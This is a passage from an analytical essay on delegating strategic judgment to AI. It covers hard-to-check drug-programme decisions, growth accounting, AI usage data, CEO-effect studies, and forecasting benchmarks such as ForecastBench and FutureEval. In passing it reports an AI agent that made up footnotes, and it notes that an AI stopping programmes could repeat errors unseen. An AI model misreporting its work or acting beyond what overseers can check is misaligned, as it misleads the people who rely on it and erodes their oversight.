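Checking whether it matters could take much longer. Scientists first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and showed how to use CRISPR as a programmable gene-cutting tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. Anyone judging the discovery in 1990 would have had little reason to think it valuable. Most odd patterns in DNA never become tools, so CRISPR's history doesn't predict what will happen with this system.

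### Is this programme worth ten years?

Scientific decisions are cheap to check when a laboratory can repeat the relevant test many times and the test directly measures what people want to know, such as whether a molecule binds. Checking whether a drug helps patients is expensive, but a large trial can usually settle it.

The decision to spend ten years on a disease is harder to check, even after they are over. If the drug fails, the company may have chosen the wrong molecule for the right protein. Even if it succeeds, another programme might have done more good with the same money. A rival's drug may also already treat most patients by the time the company finishes, which could reduce the value of success. Choosing well takes research taste, the skill of telling which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and the outcome of one programme is very little evidence of that skill.

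Companies reduce this problem by deciding in stages, with a chance to stop after each trial, rather than committing to the full ten years at the start. Forecasts of the next trial's result could also test part of the judgment sooner. A manager or an AI could therefore build a track record on the smaller decisions within a programme.

But that record would be one-sided, because only the candidates that a company continues face the later tests. In Scannell and Bosley's example, the company wrongly rejects about 40 good candidates out of 1,400 and never learns which they were. An AI with authority to stop programmes could make the same mistake repeatedly without anyone noticing. The remedy is to continue with a few randomly chosen rejected candidates anyway. This is affordable when testing whether a protein binds, since a laboratory can add 100 rejected designs to its next batch. But taking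 just one rejected drug through phases 1 and 2 would cost about $55 million and take about four years, and most rejected drugs would fail whether or not the AI had good judgment.

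## Whether value comes from many routine tasks or a few strategic judgments

A drug company chooses a disease to work on only a few times a decade, but it handles orders, invoices and staff rotas every day. The more its hard-to-check choices are worth compared with the routine work, the more it loses by keeping those choices for people. Some economists expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work throughout the economy. Several leaders of AI companies have emphasised research, where one good choice might be worth more than millions of ordinary tasks.

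### The growth accounts

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They start from growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour among its causes. From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research and development (R&D) by private companies with about 0.2 percentage points of that. Public R&D is a much smaller expense, but more of its benefits go to people outside the organizations that do it, and Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2 points.

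| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Rough share |
|---|---|---|
| More equipment and buildings per worker | 0.95 | 50% |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Everything else, such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge | 0.55 | 30% |

R&D therefore accounts for about 20% of the growth. This may be too low, since companies buy some equipment only because research has made it worth buying. In the standard growth model, investment keeps pace with output, and each percentage point of growth from research eventually brings 1/0.6, or about 1.7, points of growth in output per hour. The 0.6 is the labour elasticity of output: 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%. Counting the extra equipment raises R&D's share to about 35%, still well under half.

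Erdil and Barnett estimate that the elasticity of output with respect to labour is about five times that for R&D. Doubling all labour would raise output by about 52%, and doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. Even if research caused all growth in productivity beyond what extra equipment explains, R&D's elasticity would be only about 0.3 by their estimate, half that of labour.

These comparisons are about totals, and the same figures lead to a different answer about where to put one more AI worker. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so adding 1% to all labour costs 20 times as much as adding 1% to research labour, but raises output only five times as much. An extra dollar of research labour would therefore add about four times as much output as an extra dollar of labour elsewhere. The advantage shrinks if much of R&D's contribution comes from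 laboratories and equipment, as Erdil and Barnett suggest it might.

A company may still prefer to use AI for ordinary work, because competitors and customers receive most of the benefit of its research. This helps explain why Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from automating ordinary office work than from Nobel-level models that only assist researchers. AI companies' revenue would therefore understate the value of research to everyone else.

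### When AI can take over a researcher's job

Erdil and Barnett also think that AI will be able to do most other jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. They looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six required only abstract reasoning. Just one of the five most important tasks did. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Their own labels are rough, and they used GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations.

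Critics of the essay expect companies to automate AI research unusually early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves more. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and AI companies understand it better than they understand any other industry.

Progress in 2026 fits neither order neatly. In February, a writer at Epoch AI asked AI agents to copy a finished article to a newsletter site, a tedious part of a job that takes about two hours. One agent struggled to copy the text at all, and another copied it but made up the footnotes (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Nine months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof. Agents have improved since February, so the test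 is a poor guide to what they can do now, but AI doesn't master tasks in order of how easy people find them. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so its early automation is consistent with what Erdil and Barnett say about medical scientists.

The debate about R&D is only partly about strategic judgment. Most of a scientist's hours go to routine work such as preparing samples, and much strategic judgment happens outside research. The growth accounts put better management under "everything else". Even if broad automation is worth far more than automated research, some of its value could come from managers' decisions.

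### When one choice outweighs a million tasks

Erdil and Barnett point out that three of the five benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, involve research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all run companies that sell AI. They were also describing how large the benefits could be, which they could do without estimating what share comes from research.

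Suppose AI saves a company $20 on each of a million routine tasks, or $20 million in total. If the company has $1 billion to invest, AI could add as much value with a single decision that raises the expected return by two percentage points.

Public policy offers larger examples. In 2003, the US government launched PEPFAR, which pays for HIV treatment and prevention, mostly in Africa. The State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives, a benefit far greater than any plausible saving on government paperwork.

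But people chose PEPFAR without AI, so the lives it saved don't measure what delegating that choice would have been worth. An AI that also recommended PEPFAR would have added almost nothing. Famous successes are also a biased sample, since for every bold policy that worked there may be several failures that few people remember.

A stronger criticism of the growth accounts is that output per hour leaves out much of what people value about medical research. A cheap cure for a common cancer might add little to GDP, and could even reduce it by cutting spending on treatment, but it would be enormously valuable to patients. Critics add that a government may care more about military technology than about growth, and so may automate weapons or chip research first, even if automating shops and offices would make the country richer.

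### Whether AI research is an exception

AI research might also be more valuable than its historical share of growth suggests, because better AI could do more AI research, which would produce still better AI. Erdil and Barnett reply that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. How much this limits them depends on how well ideas can substitute for experiments.

Suppose ideas, *I*, and computing for experiments, *C*, both start at 1 and matter equally. If they replace each other only as easily as labour and equipment do in US manufacturing, where Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the speed of research is

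(½*I*^(−3/7) + ½*C*^(−3/7))^(−7/3).

With ten times as many ideas and the same computing, research goes about 2.4 times as fast. With unlimited ideas, it goes at most about five times as fast. If the elasticity were 1 or higher, the speedup would have no limit. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the figure from manufacturing is only a guess.

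The formula includes the quantity of ideas, but their quality also matters. A researcher who chooses experiments that are twice as informative learns as much as another would with twice as many computers. Better research taste could therefore loosen the limit, even though more ideas of the same quality would not.

### An early estimate of the gains

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu published a much lower estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy, at an average saving of about 14%. On these figures, productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade.

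He then reduced the figure to 0.53% because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Easy tasks, such as confirming the identity of someone locked out of an account, have a clear measure of success. Hard tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depend on context and have no objective measure of success. Acemoglu expected AI to learn hard tasks mostly by imitating people, which would limit how much it could improve on their performance.

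The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Acemoglu relied on experiments with the AI systems of 2022 and 2023, which could do far fewer tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* has since modelled US growth in 2030 at anywhere from roughly its normal rate to faster than any in economic history, depending on what the reader assumes about AI's abilities and how widely companies adopt it. This range shows how much Acemoglu's estimate depended on his assumptions, though it doesn't show which assumptions are right.

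His distinction between tasks has held up better than his number because it resembles Wei's explanation of why AI improves fastest where success is easy to score. His method also gives little weight to strategic judgment, because it counts savings on individual tasks but not the gains from choosing better tasks.

### What people use AI for

Records of how people use AI are more recent, though they count uses rather than measure their value. Software supplies much of the demand but is a poor test here because much of it is easy to check. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) classifies what Claude produced in chats and in Anthropic's office product, and leaves out sessions in its programming tool. Documents and reports made up 20% of the work conversations, explanations 9%, emails 7%, and analyses and summaries 6%.

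Use is also spreading to more kinds of tasks. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder. This is roughly what Erdil and Barnett would predict, since they expect small gains in many places.

Managers made up 23% of the people in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of the sessions. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacked the judgment and awareness of context their work required. People with at least 15 years' experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. They may be right, though they may also be overrating skills they are proud of.

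People seem to spend more on AI for tasks from better-paid jobs. Anthropic measured the cost of work conversations in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the lowest-paid third. Marketing managers, for example, earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many. Conversation length is also a weak guide to value, since a pharmacist's short question about a dangerous dose may matter more than a long marketing plan.

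### Scientists and their ideas

Scientists are a better test, because Anthropic asked them which parts of their work matter most. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these shares:

| Activity | Researchers' time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
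|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Coming up with ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

In a survey of 528 scientists, ideas and hypotheses ranked first in importance to research results. But they made up a smaller share of scientists' Claude use than of their working time. For ideas to account for half the value of the Claude sessions, the average session on them would have to be worth about 23 times as much as the average session on other work. That is possible in science, where a lab can spend years on one hypothesis.

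The 4.2% may also be too low. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic suggests that scientists often develop ideas during sessions that its software classed as something else. Some scientists may also enjoy developing ideas and want to keep doing it themselves.

A study of ChatGPT gives a different impression because it counts users as well as messages. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's summary of the results, *Science at the Frontier*. That share can include scientists who seldom used it for ideas.

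Scientists don't necessarily delegate the choice of question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked the AI what to investigate while exploring a field, but typically supplied specific research questions themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate them. In those cases the AI was giving advice, and the records don't show how often that advice changed what anyone studied.

All these figures also reflect what people already trust AI to do. Scientists may rarely use AI for ideas because they can't tell whether its ideas are good, which is what we would expect if the most valuable judgments are hard to verify. They could also be avoiding it because its ideas aren't worth having.

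### What chief executives are worth

A chief executive makes many of a company's most strategic decisions. If better strategic judgment is worth a great deal, companies with better chief executives should do noticeably better than others.

In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated how much top chief executives differ in talent. In their model, the largest companies hire the most talented chief executives because the same improvement is worth more in a larger company. They inferred the differences in talent from pay and company size, and estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%.

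For a company worth $100 billion, that is $16 million. This is enough to explain why the best CEO earns several times as much as the 250th, but it is much smaller than the effect people often attribute to great leaders.

This is weaker evidence against the value of strategic judgment than it appears. Gabaix and Landier compared people who had all reached the top of large companies. If every one of them achieved 60% of what was possible, they would have found no difference in talent, yet an AI that achieved 90% would make the company 50% more valuable. Their method also relies on boards being able to recognise talent, since otherwise pay would be a poor measure of it. People who think strategic judgment is hard to verify have reason to doubt that boards can recognise it.

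Other researchers have studied how much of the variation in companies' profits depends on who is in charge, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. Their estimates of this "CEO effect" have often been between 10% and 30%.

Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that chance could produce much of the effect. If a company's yearly profits were pure luck and three chief executives each served for five years, their average results would still differ. On average, those differences would account for 2/14, or about 14%, of the variation in the company's profits. Fitza concluded that the effects in earlier studies were hard to distinguish from what chance alone would produce.

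Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 with a paper whose title begins *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*. They used a different statistical method that allows more for how few years of results each CEO has. Fitza answered in the same journal that luck could also be mistaken for skill with their method, in a paper subtitled *Reaffirming that the CEO effect is mostly due to chance*.

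*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), a study of Danish companies by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, avoids part of the problem by using illness as a natural experiment. Profits fell when a chief executive went into hospital, and the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. Illness is largely a matter of chance, so this is good evidence that chief executives matter. But an absent chief executive also can't sign contracts or settle arguments, so the fall in profits doesn't show how much their strategic judgment is worth.

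The dispute is evidence that such judgment is hard to verify. Researchers have decades of profit data from thousands of companies and still disagree about whether chief executives as a group do better or worse than luck would explain. Judging a single chief executive is harder still. Suppose a good one adds one percentage point to a company's yearly return, which normally varies by about eight points from year to year for other reasons. Distinguishing that person from an average chief executive by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 250 years of results. Judging an AI in the same job would take as long, unless many companies used it at once.

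### Checking routine work by sampling

Routine decisions are easier to check because there are so many of them. If an AI processes 10,000 invoices a month, a clerk can check 300 at random. If the clerk finds no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the invoices are wrong. A company that enters only three new markets in a decade makes too few of those decisions to check them by sampling.

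Sampling gives less protection when mistakes are shared. If one copy of an AI misapplies a new tax rule, every copy will, and an error-free sample from the month before the rule took effect can't reveal the problem.

Even sampling takes attention, which Anthropic's own staff are short of. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers began to put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise. Anthropic is an unusual company with an interest in showing that its product is useful, but it may give an early view of how delegating routine work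 changes what people do.

### Why the shares don't add up

Much routine work is only as valuable as the aim it serves, so the value of the work and the value of the strategy multiply. The debate so far has treated them as separate amounts, which they sometimes are. For example, if AI saves $5 on each invoice, the company gains $5 per invoice whatever its strategy.

Suppose a company's value is the amount of routine work it does times the quality of its strategy. It starts with 100 units of work and a strategy of quality 1. AI can do 90% of each employee's job, so the same staff can handle ten times as much work. AI can also raise the quality of the strategy by 20%.

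| | Old strategy | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units of work | 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 units of work | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Using AI for both routine work and strategy raises the company's value by 1,100. If the company improves its strategy first, the strategy adds 20, or 2% of the gain, and automating the routine work then adds 1,080. If it automates the routine work first, that adds 900 and the better strategy then adds 200, or 18% of the gain. Neither share is more correct. Growth accounting has a similar problem when it credits equipment and research separately.

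Amodei has moved towards a similar view. Fortune (2026) reports that he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January, but by May described automation as a multiplier of output.

Multiplication may even overstate the total value when one step limits all the others. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory has 50 hypotheses and can test ten a year, generating another 50 adds no results by itself, while an AI that doubled the number of tests would double the results. Better judgment about which ten to test would still help, and it would help more as the list grew.

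A model of research output in *How scientists use Claude* gives an idea of how much these limits matter. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the model's results for statistics and computer science. Output would roughly double at AI's current abilities, and would rise up to 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. Those steps include choosing the questions as well as analysing the data, so routine work alone can't account for the larger figure.

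The same multiplication applies to mistakes. In the example, a strategy that is 20% worse loses the company 20 before it automates its routine work and 200 afterwards. Delegating the routine work therefore increases both the gains from good strategic judgment and the losses from bad judgment, without making either easier to recognise.

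## The case for testing judgment by its forecasting record

Choosing a strategy requires beliefs about the future, and people can often score those beliefs long before they can judge the strategy. The directors in the earlier example couldn't know whether regulators would turn hostile in six years, but they could check how often the AI that raised this objection had correctly predicted what regulators would do over the following six months.

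Suppose a company would gain £100 million from building a battery factory if a government subsidy survives, and lose £60 million if it doesn't. If the chance of survival is *p*, the expected gain in millions is 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 37.5%. A director who puts the chance at 60% should vote to build, and one who puts it at 25% should vote against. To find out whose estimate deserves more weight, the company can ask both directors, and an AI, several hundred questions about votes, prices and court rulings that events will settle within months. This test leaves open whether skill at such questions carries over to long-range strategy.

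### From Tetlock's experts to AI strategists

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts by their forecasts in the 1980s. Tetlock had noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected economic and political predictions that events could prove right or wrong, then waited for the outcomes. In 2005 he reported that the specialists had done barely better than random guessing. He later found a small group of people who did much better, whom he called superforecasters.

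Harford adds that experts and AI language models are both good at giving plausible justifications for themselves, but a wrong forecast is harder to explain away.

In February 2025, Ozzie Gooen, who has spent several years building decision-analysis software, applied the same idea to strategic thinking by AI. He argued that AI systems could take over much of the analysis that people now get from public intellectuals, and could earn trust through consistent, verifiable performance. He accepted that strategy is harder to verify than a mathematical proof, but thought that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were a pretty good test. He also pointed out that AI had become good at parts of programming that are hard to verify.

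Gooen also argues that people seldom test human strategists. Human thinkers get as little feedback on speculative questions as AIs do, and Gooen expects that most prominent people would refuse to take a test. He also says that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, so companies probably chose them for other skills. He gives no source for that figure, but the comparison between AIs and humans doesn't depend on it. If a board rejects an AI's advice because nobody has tested the AI's judgment, it could raise the same objection to advice from its chief executive.

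One reader replied that strategic questions are hard to test, so people might never trust an AI enough to use it. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult. He also conceded that forecasting organisations have struggled to produce estimates that are relevant to real decisions, and that decision makers often ignore the ones that are.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Here is how one of the directors might score on four questions.

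| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator approve the licence by June? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will the main rival cut its prices this year? | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Will parliament pass the new tax? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Will the central bank hold interest rates in March? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

The director's average is 0.125. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

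The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a director believes that an event has a 70% chance and states *q*, the expected score is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The expected score is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 0.7. Claiming 90% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. If the rule used the plain gap instead of the squared one, the honest answer of 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, while claiming certainty would score only 0.30. That rule would reward exaggeration, and developers who trained an AI on it would teach it to overstate its confidence.

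### How many questions a track record needs

Suppose one forecaster would average 0.15 in the long run and another 0.17. On any single question luck can easily put the worse one ahead, so assume that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. The number of shared questions needed to tell them apart is then

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441.

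The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). A company that makes five strategic decisions a year would need about 88 years to collect 441 of them, even if each had a clear result. The case for testing judgment therefore relies on proxy questions that resolve soon.

An AI can also answer forecasting questions quickly and cheaply. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander says he bought a forecast from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, 441 forecasts would cost about $3,500. Hiring human superforecasters for a single question can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

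The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one election may all depend on the same surprise. If questions come in groups of ten and the differences between the two forecasters have a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, to about 1,235. Halving the gap between the forecasters to 0.01 would quadruple the number needed.

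### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It issues 500 questions every two weeks. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One from September 2025 asked whether US health officials would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Both halves count equally.

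Epoch AI points out that the systems can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the systems make their forecasts. Several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from tests on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, casts doubt on those claims because search results can reveal the answers, and because a model can't reliably ignore information it already has.

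AI forecasting has improved quickly. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster humans or generative AI* (2023) found that GPT-4 did worse than a human crowd. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

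If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Failing to find a difference with such tests doesn't establish that there is none. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

By October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, according to Harford. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. The scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Someone who gave each event on a list a 68.9% chance would score 68.9 if all of them happened. Even the best forecasters, human or AI, are closer on this index to guessing than to perfection.

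### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters' score comes from forecasts they made in July 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer today. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Normally they discuss each question and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better than individuals.

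The comparison may also be unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement pointed out that it compared one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This objection matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute says that market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events, but one of its examples was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment thinks a sports database is enough to answer that, and that its clients bring it much harder problems.

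To account for differences in difficulty, the benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's score on each market question. For example, if the price implies an 80% chance and the event happens, the price scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, which becomes −0.03 after the adjustment. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that the superforecasters averaged −0.0173 and Cassi's system −0.0220, so both did better than the market.

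Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had faced a favorable mix of questions, and found that correcting for the mix would improve their score very slightly. But only 57 of their market questions have resolved, far fewer than the 441 in the earlier example. The adjustment also treats the market as a fixed standard. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin is harder now, and the comparison understates how good the AI systems are.

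The published index exaggerates the change. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, they scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Their index fell because the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which had risen by 37%.

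A new round of human forecasts could settle much of this argument. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but in mid-October Harford reported that it was still gathering the forecasts. In late November the July result was still the standard evidence for parity.

### Market prices in the questions

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. An AI can therefore do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. This matters for delegation because a company deciding whether to build a factory will rarely have a market price to copy.

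Dominus calculated the score on market questions of a forecaster that only copied the market price. In August it was 70.9, which is 4.7 points below the superforecasters and 5.7 below Cassi's system. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market. A few of the 527 would look better than the market by luck, and after a correction for this, none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better without the correction, and it is reasonable to judge them by that result because other people had singled them out before Dominus began.

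The superforecasters saw the price too, and some mentioned it in their reasoning, so it gave AI no special advantage. But the price inflates the scores of weak systems. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those models had no access to news, so they are a poor guide to how well a system with a search engine could do without a price.

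*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known firm called Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion about leading general-purpose models. It found that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to the price as the models did, though the comparison used only one round of human forecasts.

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the system did as well as the market but no better, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%.

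That last comparison is much weaker than it sounds. A forecast of 89% scores 0.012 when the event happens and a forecast of 92% scores 0.006, so the superforecasters' certainty barely improved on either score. If the Fed had surprised them, they would have scored 1. The Fed also has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so 441 decisions would take 55 years.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournament avoids the problem of an old human baseline, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. According to *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its site and asked them 99 questions, such as what petrol would cost in the US in April. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the professionals'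 answers so that the bots couldn't copy them.

The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on 198 other questions, so lucky guesses on the shared questions didn't affect which bots were chosen. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score for a question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. A negative score means the humans did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for every season so far. The last column of the table converts these averages into probabilities.

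| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, if the humans gave it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

In July, Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that the professionals were winning by a large margin. That was true until mid-2025, but by summer 2026 they led by only 0.26 points per question. The *p*-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94% of the time. These figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better than the other.

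Running more seasons would help only slowly. The spring results varied so much between questions that reliably detecting a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions, or 17 seasons of that size. At three seasons a year, that would take nearly six years, and the bots would be very different by then.

The best individual people were still ahead. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and six professionals finished in the top ten, compared with nine in the spring. The bot team was also a select group. A team of all 274 bots would have lost by about 12 points per question, so an organisation that picked a bot without checking its record could do much worse than these results suggest.

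### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also done well in open competition. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions, people finished first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was first and AI held five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the summer contest was still running.

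With fifty questions, rankings depend a great deal on luck. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville considers the Cups more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Rankings also depend on how many questions people answer. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring, but only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

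Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Results from FutureEval, the stricter test, support "equals" better than "beats". Alexander is describing specialised systems, and puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

How much further AI can improve at forecasting is uncertain. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. If they are right, a forecasting record could still help identify poor judges, but it would become less useful for choosing between the best people and the best AI systems.

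## Whether accuracy on near questions shows good strategic judgment

Someone with an excellent record of forecasting the next few months may still be a poor strategist. Anyone who uses that record to judge strategic ability assumes that short-range forecasting skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead, and that a forecaster who predicts events well can also predict the results of each available choice. They also assume that good forecasters know which questions to ask, and that the record stays informative after developers start training AI systems to improve it.

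### From months to decades

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some for the next few years and others as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that accuracy on those 38 questions would show whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust, but it didn't. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks to humanity. On average, accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

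This means that knowing who had been accurate gave no help in choosing between optimists and pessimists. It doesn't show that good short-term forecasters are bad long-term ones, since nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet. The study could also have missed a weak correlation between skill and risk estimates. If skill explains 30% of the variation in accuracy scores and luck explains the rest, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.11. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance.

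The 38 questions may not have measured much skill. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they beat neither a formula that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about figures that kept moving as before.

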